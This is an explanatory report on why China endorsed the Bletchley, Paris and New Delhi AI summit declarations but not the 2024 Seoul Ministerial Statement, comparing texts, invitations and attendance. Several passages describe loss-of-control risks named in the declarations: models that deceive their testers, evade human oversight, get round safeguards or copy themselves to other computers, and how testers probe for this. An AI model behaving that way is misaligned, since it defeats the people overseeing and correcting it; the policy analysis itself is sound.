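# China's choices on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summit declarations

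## The summits, their declarations and China's record

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one joint declaration. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations. In Seoul, Chinese officials attended the ministers' session, but China did not join the statement on severe AI risks that 27 countries and the European Union adopted there.

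### Frontier AI and why governments began to meet

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Familiar examples include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The category changes as more advanced models are released, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is.

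The governments at Bletchley had two kinds of danger in mind. The first is that people may deliberately misuse a powerful model, for instance to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The second is "loss of control", which here means that the model itself acts against human intent in a way that people cannot correct or stop. A system that pursues a badly specified goal and can deceive its testers or copy itself to other computers would be enough to cause this, even without feelings or malice. In this report, "catastrophic-risk language" means any wording that AI could cause catastrophic or severe harm, or could escape human control.

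The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the British hosts' account of why the summit took place in 2023. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and believed there was little time to act. They regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. In the declaration, they also accepted that many of the risks cross borders and call for international cooperation. They did not all rank the dangers the same way, and some suggested that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might be an urgent threat in their own right. As the host, Britain had every reason to stress agreement in its summary.

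### From safety to impact

The Bletchley summit brought together about 150 people and focused on frontier safety. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. On the second, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of AI companies and agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after release, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). These governments were among the participants Britain called "like-minded", a smaller group made up mostly of democracies. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, and other countries soon set up similar bodies.

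The Seoul meeting was smaller and had a wider agenda. *The AI Seoul Summit*, written by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how "innovation" and "inclusivity" joined safety as official themes. Allen and Adamson see some merit in the criticism that this diluted the series. Leaders met online on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on linking national AI safety institutes into a network. Ministers met in person the next day and adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. In it they committed to identifying risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability or danger beyond which a model counts as posing severe risk unless its developer adds safeguards. Sixteen companies, including at least one from China, made separate safety commitments.

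France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about adoption and investment. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, reports that investment commitments exceeded €109 billion and that AI safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. The United States and Britain declined to endorse the Paris statement. A year later India organised its AI Impact Summit around seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency. This time the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the series as moving from safety to action to impact. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027, according to CEPA's *AI Summitry*.

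Between Seoul and New Delhi, the agenda moved away from catastrophic risk and the number of endorsers grew. A government with doubts about either the subject or the other endorsers would have found the later texts easier to accept, which makes China's record harder to interpret.

### What it means to endorse a declaration

A summit declaration creates no legal duty, needs no ratification by parliaments and is not enforced by courts. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) records that, before the Seoul summit, the European Commission classed all three planned texts as non-binding instruments. A country endorses a declaration by being named as a party to it, although officials and journalists often write that countries "signed". India's draft of 10 February 2026, which the Council circulated under the title *AI Impact Summit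 Declaration* (2026), ended with the words "Endorsing countries" and three placeholders, A, B and C.

The host drafts each summit's declaration. The series has no permanent organisation behind it, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes host-driven agendas and a secretariat that is still ad hoc. Other governments can press for changes, but mostly before the summit. European Union documents on Seoul give a rare view of the timetable. The Commission presented drafts to member states on 8 May 2024, collected written comments and returned with revised versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit opened. It had to shorten its usual procedure because the organisers were late in telling it that they wanted governments to adopt any documents.

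The Paris statement was prepared in much the same way. EU member states approved the text on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The version that the Council circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of countries. The wording changed slightly after that. In the draft, participants had worked towards "a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance, but in the text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, they only take note of discussions in other forums.

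A government can also endorse a declaration with reservations. Italy voted for the Paris text but put on record that it might not join the statement's main practical project, a platform for public-interest AI, because it knew too little about the platform. All these papers come from the European side, and they don't show when Beijing saw the drafts or what changes it sought.

### Not invited, absent, or present without endorsing

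China may be missing from a list of endorsers because the host never invited it, as happened with the Seoul leaders' session. Allen and Adamson report that the organisers, as at Bletchley, invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China therefore did not meaningfully turn down the Seoul Declaration or its annex, which the leaders adopted at their session.

A government may also receive an invitation and stay away. China did not do this at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

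China attended the AI Seoul Summit in person on 22 May 2024 and took part in that day's safety discussions, but it did not join the ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* records China's participation and does not list it among the parties to the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and MLex's same-day report, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), match this account.

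China could very probably have endorsed the ministerial statement. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contains 20 governments, and 19 of them endorsed the statement. Eight countries that are not on the list also endorsed it. The list may be incomplete, since the hosts promised representatives of 30 countries in their programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Even so, it is hard to believe that the hosts invited China to the session and then barred only China from endorsing the statement. This is an inference, because none of these documents records that China was offered the statement and refused it.

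Even careful writers have confused these situations. Caroli counts 11 endorsers at Seoul, mostly Western, which is correct for the leaders' declaration but leaves out the ministers' statement, the only Seoul text on which China had a choice. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada made the opposite error, reporting that Chinese representatives had signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. China is not on the official list of signatories. China's role on the second day at Bletchley is less clear. Britain did not count China among the like-minded participants, but China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister had attended a ministerial meeting that day, as The Japan Times (2023) reported.

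The table lists the texts. Signatory counts for Paris and New Delhi vary between sources, partly because countries can join late. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit.

| Text | Date | Adopters | Could China have endorsed it? | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
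| Bletchley safety-testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with AI companies | Apparently not; it came from the like-minded group | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No; not invited to the leaders' session | No |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the declaration) | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No; not invited to the leaders' session | No |
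| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Very probably; it attended the session | No |
| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on Canada's list; 61 in CSIS's count | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at adoption; 89 on a later list | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul figures come from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all three texts. For New Delhi, the lower figure comes from Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and the higher one from *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

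### China's own proposal

China set out its position before the first of these declarations. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. China's ambassador then sent it to the UN Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

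Under the initiative, all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and developing countries should have more say in how the world governs it. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, almost certainly a reference to American export controls on advanced chips. It wants rules based on broad consensus and full respect for differences between countries' policies, and it supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

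The initiative also covers safety. China calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The wording is general, however. The initiative does not treat frontier models as a separate class or use the word "catastrophic".

A government with these views could have endorsed the Bletchley Declaration fairly comfortably, but could also have found reasons to avoid a text with roots in a like-minded group. The strength of the second point is open to interpretation, because the passage on exclusive groups concerns attempts to stop other countries from developing AI, which is more serious than leaving a country off the guest list for a video call. The initiative is also a public document, written to win support among developing countries as well as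 to state policy. Its main value as evidence is its date, which shows that Beijing took these positions before making any of the choices in the table and so cannot have invented them afterwards as an excuse.

### The puzzle

In November 2023 China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later it attended the ministers' talks in Seoul but did not endorse their statement, which went into more detail about some of the same dangers. In February 2025 it endorsed a Paris statement that hardly mentioned them. This record is consistent with Beijing accepting catastrophic-risk language only when it is vague, but more than the wording changed between the summits. Seoul's ministers met a day after a leaders' session that had excluded China, and their statement gave a central role to AI safety institutes, of which China had none at the time.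 In Paris the host had shifted the agenda towards development, and the United States did not endorse the statement. Beijing has also raised catastrophic risk in its own speeches. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of encouraging statements compiled by a group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI.

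The British and Japanese accounts of Seoul give no reason for China's decision not to sign, and its absence from the list of signatories explains little by itself. At Paris, Britain and the United States both declined to sign, but for different reasons. Britain wanted the statement to go further, telling reporters that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States reportedly objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

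China's motives therefore have to be inferred from several kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness. The wording of a declaration shows what China might have objected to, but not whether it did. Invitations and attendance show which choices it had. Chinese officials' statements are the most direct evidence, but also the most guarded, because they are made for an audience. The wording, the other countries involved and the forum all changed at once across the three summits, so China's choices on other AI documents help to separate their effects. Its conduct at home gives some indication of whether it takes frontier risk seriously when there is no declaration to sign.

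## What the texts ask of those who endorse them

The Bletchley text asks governments mainly to study the dangers of frontier AI together, the Seoul text to measure those dangers, and the Paris text to spread access to AI and its benefits.

If the wording decided China's choices, the Seoul statement should contain something that the Bletchley and Paris texts lack, or omit something found in both. The table compares the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and the final Paris statement from the website of the Prime Minister of Canada. The numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs of the Seoul statement, with P for the preamble and W for the closing part, "Way Forward".

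| | Bletchley Declaration (China endorsed) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (China did not endorse) | Paris statement (China endorsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the worst harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", for example from chemical or biological weapons (1.3) | None; the one mention of risk concerns information integrity |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that evade human oversight, deceive people or replicate without permission (1.4) | None |
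| Commitments on testing and thresholds | Developers carry the main responsibility for testing; governments work on metrics and tools; no thresholds | Governments promote external evaluations (1.2), write testing guidelines (1.6) and aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris (W3) | None; participants "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
| Role of AI safety institutes | None | A "unique role"; they or "other relevant institutions" share evaluation datasets (1.6) | None |
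| Forum for further work | Existing international forums and future AI safety summits | The Paris summit, the safety institutes and an international scientific report (1.6, W2, W3) | Two planned United Nations bodies; coming events include the 2025 WAIC |
| Human rights and values | Human rights and fundamental freedoms | Human rights and fundamental freedoms; "shared values and mutual trust" (3.1) | Human rights law, humanitarian law, gender equality |
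| Development and capacity building | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Training, joint research and a larger role for developing countries (3.2, 3.3) | A central aim, with a new platform for public-interest AI |
| Deference to national circumstances | Strong: approaches "may differ" | Weaker: "different domestic capacities" (P2), "respective jurisdictions" (1.2) | Strong: countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" |

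### Bletchley: a strong warning and a light agenda

The Bletchley Declaration contains the most alarming sentence in any of the three texts, which warns that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They admitted that people do not fully understand these models' capabilities and therefore find them hard to predict.

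The Bletchley Declaration says little about loss of control. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting a model to pursue what people actually want. "Issues of control" appears once more, in a passage on what developers should try to prevent. The declaration does not describe what a model out of control would do, so a government could endorse the phrase while thinking the problem remote.

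After this warning, the governments gave themselves fairly little to do. They called a deeper understanding of the risks and possible responses especially urgent. Their agenda for frontier AI combines a shared scientific picture of the dangers with risk-based policies that each country would build for itself, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Seoul statement and never in the Paris one. Each country could even classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Developers are mainly responsible for testing their models, and governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans.

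Endorsing the Bletchley Declaration required almost no new work from China. It had to keep talking and support an international research network, but it could write its own rules at its own pace. China's endorsement is therefore good evidence that it found the word "catastrophic" acceptable in a text by other governments. Because the declaration required little of any country, the endorsement doesn't show how much China was prepared to do about catastrophic risk.

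### Seoul: dangers that testers can measure

The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to "severe" risks, a milder word than the Bletchley Declaration's "catastrophic", but it describes those risks far more specifically.

Paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement gives the example of a model that can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It links this to existing law, including the conventions that ban both kinds of weapon and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. Paragraph 1.4 deals with loss of control, in which a model could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. Replication here means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps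 running there.

Testers can try to provoke these behaviours in a laboratory. They can give a model a reason to deceive its supervisor and count how often it does so, or put it on an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself. The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, which covers both what a model can do and what it tends to do. They also wanted more data on "agentic" models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they did not regard the science as settled.

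In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They also recognised an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks. They acknowledged a role in identifying risk thresholds, together with companies, researchers and other governments.

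To set a threshold for biological weapons, governments might first choose a capability to measure, such as how much a model helps an untrained person produce a pathogen. They would then decide how much help would create a severe risk if the developer took no precautions. If testers found that a model exceeded that level, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The ministers also listed factors to consider besides capability, including how well a model's safeguards resist attack and where people are likely to use it.

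In paragraph W3, the ministers also planned to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France, less than nine months later. The Bletchley Declaration sets no such target date for its work, and the only future step it schedules is another meeting in 2024.

In paragraph 1.6, the ministers affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and similar bodies, whose staff would do much of the technical work. Through these bodies, governments planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets, the sets of questions and tasks used to test a model. They also planned to write safety testing guidelines together and make their methods compatible. An evaluation dataset on dangerous biology or deception can be sensitive because it shows what testers look for and sometimes what they fear, so sharing it requires more trust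 than exchanging views at a conference.

The Seoul statement is still weakly worded. Its language mostly avoids firm commitments. Ministers "recognize our role", "plan to" share and "aim towards" compatibility, and they promised to share datasets only "as appropriate". No government undertook to hand a model to foreign testers or to stop a company from releasing one. In its press release, the UK government described the statement more boldly, as a first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the word "shared" does not appear next to "thresholds" in the text. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The press release came too late to influence China's decision, but it shows that one of the co-hosts saw the statement as a step towards common standards. A government that disliked common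 standards for its companies' models could have read the draft the same way.

Countries also stood to lose different amounts by endorsing. Rwanda or Chile could agree to promote external evaluations of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions without much consequence, since they had few such models or none. Paragraph 1.2 mattered more for China, which had several companies building advanced models. One of the largest, Tencent, was on the list of participants that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published. The paragraph mattered even more for the United States, which still endorsed the statement. A large AI industry therefore did not prevent a government from endorsing, at least if it was comfortable with the other parties and already had its own safety institute.

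### Paris: the missing thresholds

The threshold proposals were due by February 2025, but the Paris statement contains neither them nor the word "frontier". "Risk" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", and the statement has no language about catastrophic risk. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a commentary in Transformer, an online publication about AI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as calling this failure "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

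Earlier drafts of the Paris declaration contained more. In December 2024, a new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the network of AI safety institutes, was still a possibility, according to Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. An early draft also included a commitment to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. In the final text, participants only "note" those commitments, and the institutes' network no longer appears. According to an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, to "note" something is just short of ignoring it and far from endorsing it.

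Nothing in the drafts suggests that China bargained these passages away, which would have been valuable evidence of its views. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft of 30 January that already has the weaker verb, so the main cuts came earlier. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent comments, but it has no similar record for China. France had its own reasons to cut the passages. Transformer reports that Anne Bouverot, the head of the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

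The mild wording of the Paris statement looks like the host's choice. China endorsed a statement without catastrophic-risk language because no other was offered, so its endorsement does not show whether it would have rejected a stronger one.

The provisions the French did include were close to China's own programme. The participants reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Draft documents from early February gave UN bodies more prominence and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) less, according to Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that China does not belong to.

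Other passages match the Global AI Governance Initiative nearly point for point. The Paris participants stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity, included a line on "avoiding market concentration" and adopted the principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". eTrade for all points out that diplomats usually write "should" rather than "must" in such places. In the last paragraph, the participants looked forward to following up on their commitments at the 2025 WAIC in Shanghai and at events in Kigali, Thailand and the UN system. The mention of Shanghai gave China small but welcome recognition and required no concession from the other governments.

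Endorsing the text also committed China to very little. The main practical project, the platform for public-interest AI, had nine founding members in the French presidency's version of 11 February, and China was not one of them. The participants did commend the Seoul summit as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety". China endorsed that praise nine months after staying out of the ministers' statement, so it seems to have had no lasting objection to the Seoul meeting as a whole.

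### Where "democratic values" appears

The Seoul summit's language about democracy is in the leaders' Seoul Declaration, on which China had no say, and not in the ministers' statement that China stayed out of. In the declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces next to the ministers' text, leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". They also supported a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7, the group of large rich democracies.

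The ministers did not mention democratic values or the rule of law. The nearest phrase is in paragraph 3.1, where they hoped to foster "our shared values and mutual trust". Chinese officials might have disliked the word "our", but the phrase is a weak ideological test, because the ministers didn't define these values and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also endorsed the paragraph.

The two documents are more closely linked elsewhere. In their preamble, the ministers said they were building on the priorities "discussed on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit", which was the leaders' session. Paragraph 1.6, on safety institutes, largely overlaps with the leaders' annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the annex, the ten countries and the EU set out to build an international network "among key partners", a term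 they left undefined. The partners might share information about models' capabilities and risks, create evaluations and datasets together, and promote security practices to protect research.

The ministers did not mention that network, and a country without a safety institute could work through "other relevant institutions" instead. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda evidently saw no obstacle to endorsing the text. Still, the ministers' plans for sharing datasets and writing test guidelines resembled plans that a smaller group had made the day before without China. A Chinese diplomat who read both texts in May 2024 would have noticed this, and endorsing the ministers' text could have looked like taking a minor part in a project that other countries led. This objection is more plausible than one to democratic language, but it rests on the resemblance between the texts, neither of which contains an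 explanation from a Chinese official.

### Which differences could explain the choices

If a single feature of the wording decided all three choices, one that put China off should appear only in the Seoul statement, and one that attracted China should appear in both the Bletchley and Paris texts but not in the Seoul statement. A feature that fits neither pattern cannot explain the three choices by itself, although it may have mattered in combination with something else.

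Human rights fail this test because they appear in all three texts. The Paris statement goes furthest, naming human rights law, humanitarian law and gender equality in one sentence. Intellectual property also fails, because it appears in both the Seoul ministerial statement (paragraphs 2.1 and 2.3) and the Paris statement.

China endorsed the strongest language on catastrophic AI risk at Bletchley, where loss of control was also on the agenda. A general objection to such language therefore cannot explain why China did not endorse the Seoul statement, though it may have objected to discussing these risks in detail.

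References to Western-led organisations do not explain China's choices either. The Paris statement, which China endorsed, refers to several, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU and the G7's Hiroshima process. Of these, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China did not endorse, mentions only the EU, as a party. China may have welcomed the UN's prominence in the Paris statement, but it also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the UN only in connection with its development goals. It may also have welcomed the Paris statement's reference to WAIC, but it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration without one. Military AI does not explain the choices because none of the three texts is about it. The Seoul ministers' framework for managing risk covers "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and a footnote in the version of the Paris statement that the Council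 of the European Union circulated before the summit limits the statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

That leaves these differences between the Seoul statement and the other two:

- work on risk thresholds, with proposals due before the next summit
- government support for external evaluations of frontier models
- shared evaluation datasets and joint testing guidelines
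- a special role for AI safety institutes
- a detailed list of ways in which a model might escape human control
- chemical and biological weapons as an explicit example of severe risk
- the phrase "shared values", and support by name for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an expert review of the evidence
- no plain acknowledgement that national approaches may differ

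The list includes too much. By the same logic, it would have to include low-power computer chips, which the ministers recommended in paragraph 2.4 and which appear in neither of the other texts. Beijing would be very unlikely to turn down a declaration over them. Comparing only three texts can rule out some explanations, but it is a poor way to choose among the rest.

The passage on chemical and biological weapons is an unlikely reason for China not to have endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, since China belongs to both weapons conventions and voted for Security Council Resolution 1540. The scientific report is only slightly more likely, because the ministers did little more than look forward to its final version. The list of ways AI could escape control is a possible reason. It requires no action, but endorsing it means accepting that models may deceive the people who run them, and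 a government might not want to accept that in a text it had not shaped.

The provisions on thresholds, evaluations, datasets and institutes are the strongest candidates for explaining why China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement. Under these, other governments would gain some influence over how China judges the safety of Chinese models, and possibly some knowledge of how it tests them. The Seoul statement also defers less to national circumstances, which would make this worse. The Bletchley declaration included a sentence that a government could cite to justify taking a different approach. In Seoul, ministers made a narrower allowance, that testing methods should take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity".

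These four provisions, however, form a single plan and depend on one another. A threshold is useless without an evaluation to show whether a model has crossed it, and evaluations need datasets and somebody to run them. If Beijing objected to one provision, it had reason to hesitate over the rest.

The plan also can't be separated from the countries behind it. Allen and Adamson, writing about Seoul for CSIS, described the growth of safety institutes as happening "among advanced democratic countries". The United States and Britain had created the first ones, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs. A Chinese official who objected to paragraph 1.6 might have disliked the idea of state-backed testing across borders, or might have been happy with the idea but disliked the countries involved. Either objection would keep China off the list of endorsers, so its absence doesn't show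 which one applied.

### What the wording leaves open

A careful reading of a declaration can miss the reason for a refusal, as Britain's decision on the Paris statement shows. The government explained its decision, but before taking that explanation into account, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Two weeks later, the minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that the government agreed with much of the text, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government objected to what the text left out, which a clause-by-clause comparison would not have revealed.

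The Seoul text is compatible with several explanations for why China did not endorse it. China may have wanted a UN role, a stronger line on national differences or a criticism of export controls, and declined when it did not get them. It may also have had no objection to any particular clause. Beijing could have decided against endorsing before it read the final draft, or its delegation could have lacked the authority to endorse anything that day.

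Earlier drafts would help only if they showed who asked for each change. The draft of the Paris statement that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January, does not contain the "mapping" of AI governance found in the version of 7 February, and the final statement went back to the January wording. Some government or organisation evidently cared about the difference, but the drafts do not record which one. For Seoul, there is even less evidence of China's part in the drafting. A written reservation, like the one from Italy that the Council of the European Union recorded before Paris, would be the most direct proof that a government objected to a particular clause, but the British and Japanese accounts of the Seoul ministers' session mention none from China.

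Like China, Brazil and Ireland are on the Bletchley and Paris lists but not the Seoul one. Neither is among the main participants that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded at the ministers' session, so they probably did not attend. The EU, which includes Ireland, also endorsed the statement. Being missing from the Seoul list is therefore not enough to show that a country objected to the statement's risk thresholds.

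## Who was invited, who attended and who endorsed

Brazil and Ireland are missing from the Seoul list and probably did not attend. China is also missing, but it did attend. The meaning of its absence depends on which sessions the hosts opened to Chinese officials, whom Beijing sent, and what the other governments in the room did. Britain invited China to Bletchley but kept it out of public view on the second day. The Seoul hosts opened one of the two government sessions to it. France received it on much the same terms as everyone else.

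### Bletchley: an invitation that divided Britain's governing party

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, describes considerable controversy over inviting China, including within the Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider and stressing the need to work with allies. Other British politicians questioned whether China belonged in meetings about sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

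Sunak kept the invitation, and China accepted it. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also mentions the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, as participants.

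China's endorsement was a political success for Sunak. He told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China and others had said he would never get its agreement, and that "both were wrong". After so much criticism at home, he needed the endorsement. That may have made Britain readier to accept wording that suited Beijing, though no published draft shows it doing so.

### The second day at Bletchley

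On 2 November Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called a small group of like-minded senior representatives. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly. On 3 November China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended. It referred questions about the arrangements to the British, who declined to comment on any individual country.

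Reuters offered several possible reasons for the silence. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said on television on the first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may have wanted to present a united front. Protocol may also have been a reason, because Wu was junior to the other participants, who included the American vice president.

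*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023), by two fellows of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also places Wu at the closed leaders' meetings. It doesn't explain how they knew, and since they wrote it the following week, they may have relied on the Chinese ministry. The ministry spoke of a "ministerial meeting" and the British of a session of world leaders, so these could also have been two different meetings on the same day, though Reuters treated them as one.

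The record is clearer for the leaders' session, as China is not a party to the UK government's statement on safety testing that came out of it. The governments behind the statement planned to work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" and, in time, to develop shared testing standards. Reuters asked the Chinese ministry why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, and the ministry declined to say. Dowden's remark makes it unlikely that anyone had offered China the text, as Reuters assumed, so the episode is poor evidence that Beijing rejected joint testing in 2023.

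The Seoul leaders' annex of May 2024, on cooperation between safety institutes, refers to the testing statement by name and comes from the same ten countries and the EU. In the testing statement, governments recognised their "increasing role" in external evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries, and the ministers in Seoul used nearly the same words six months later. Part of the text that China could have endorsed in Seoul therefore came from a document that Britain and its partners had written without China.

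### Seoul: an invitation for one day out of two

The hosts of the Seoul summit invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of several international organisations, to its online session. At a briefing on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit, an official from South Korea's presidential office explained China's absence from the list by saying that the invitation was "discussed mainly among those who attended last year's summit" at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*.

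China attended Bletchley, so when the official said that Seoul followed the Bletchley invitation list, he or she presumably meant the list for the leaders' session. Allen and Adamson, writing for CSIS, also say that Seoul followed the Bletchley list. If so, the Korean hosts followed a decision Britain had made the previous November, and did not count Wu as having been at the leaders' session, although his ministry said he was.

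Press accounts of the Korean announcement differ on why China would miss the virtual leaders' session on the first day of the Seoul summit. Michigan Public (2024), an American radio station, reported that China "doesn't plan to participate" in the virtual summit, which suggests that China chose to stay away. In a more precise report for The Korea Times, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, Nam (2024) wrote that the hosts had not invited China to that session and that Beijing had recently confirmed a "ranking official" for the ministers' session. Another Korean official said that China had accepted an invitation to the ministers' session, according to *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024). China therefore did not boycott the leaders' session, and it attended the ministers' session on the second day willingly.

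At Bletchley in 2023, China endorsed the declaration on the first day, and the like-minded governments held their session on the second. The order was reversed in Seoul, where the smaller group met first and adopted its two texts, and China had to decide whether to endorse the ministers' statement a day later.

China attended the ministers' session on 22 May. The UK government's programme divided the session into two parts, one on AI safety and one on energy, jobs, disinformation and other side effects of AI. In the safety part, participants were to present the work of their national AI safety institutes. China had no such institute, but the British hosts said afterwards that they looked forward to "continued engagement" with China. That wording doesn't suggest an open quarrel, although hosts seldom publicise one.

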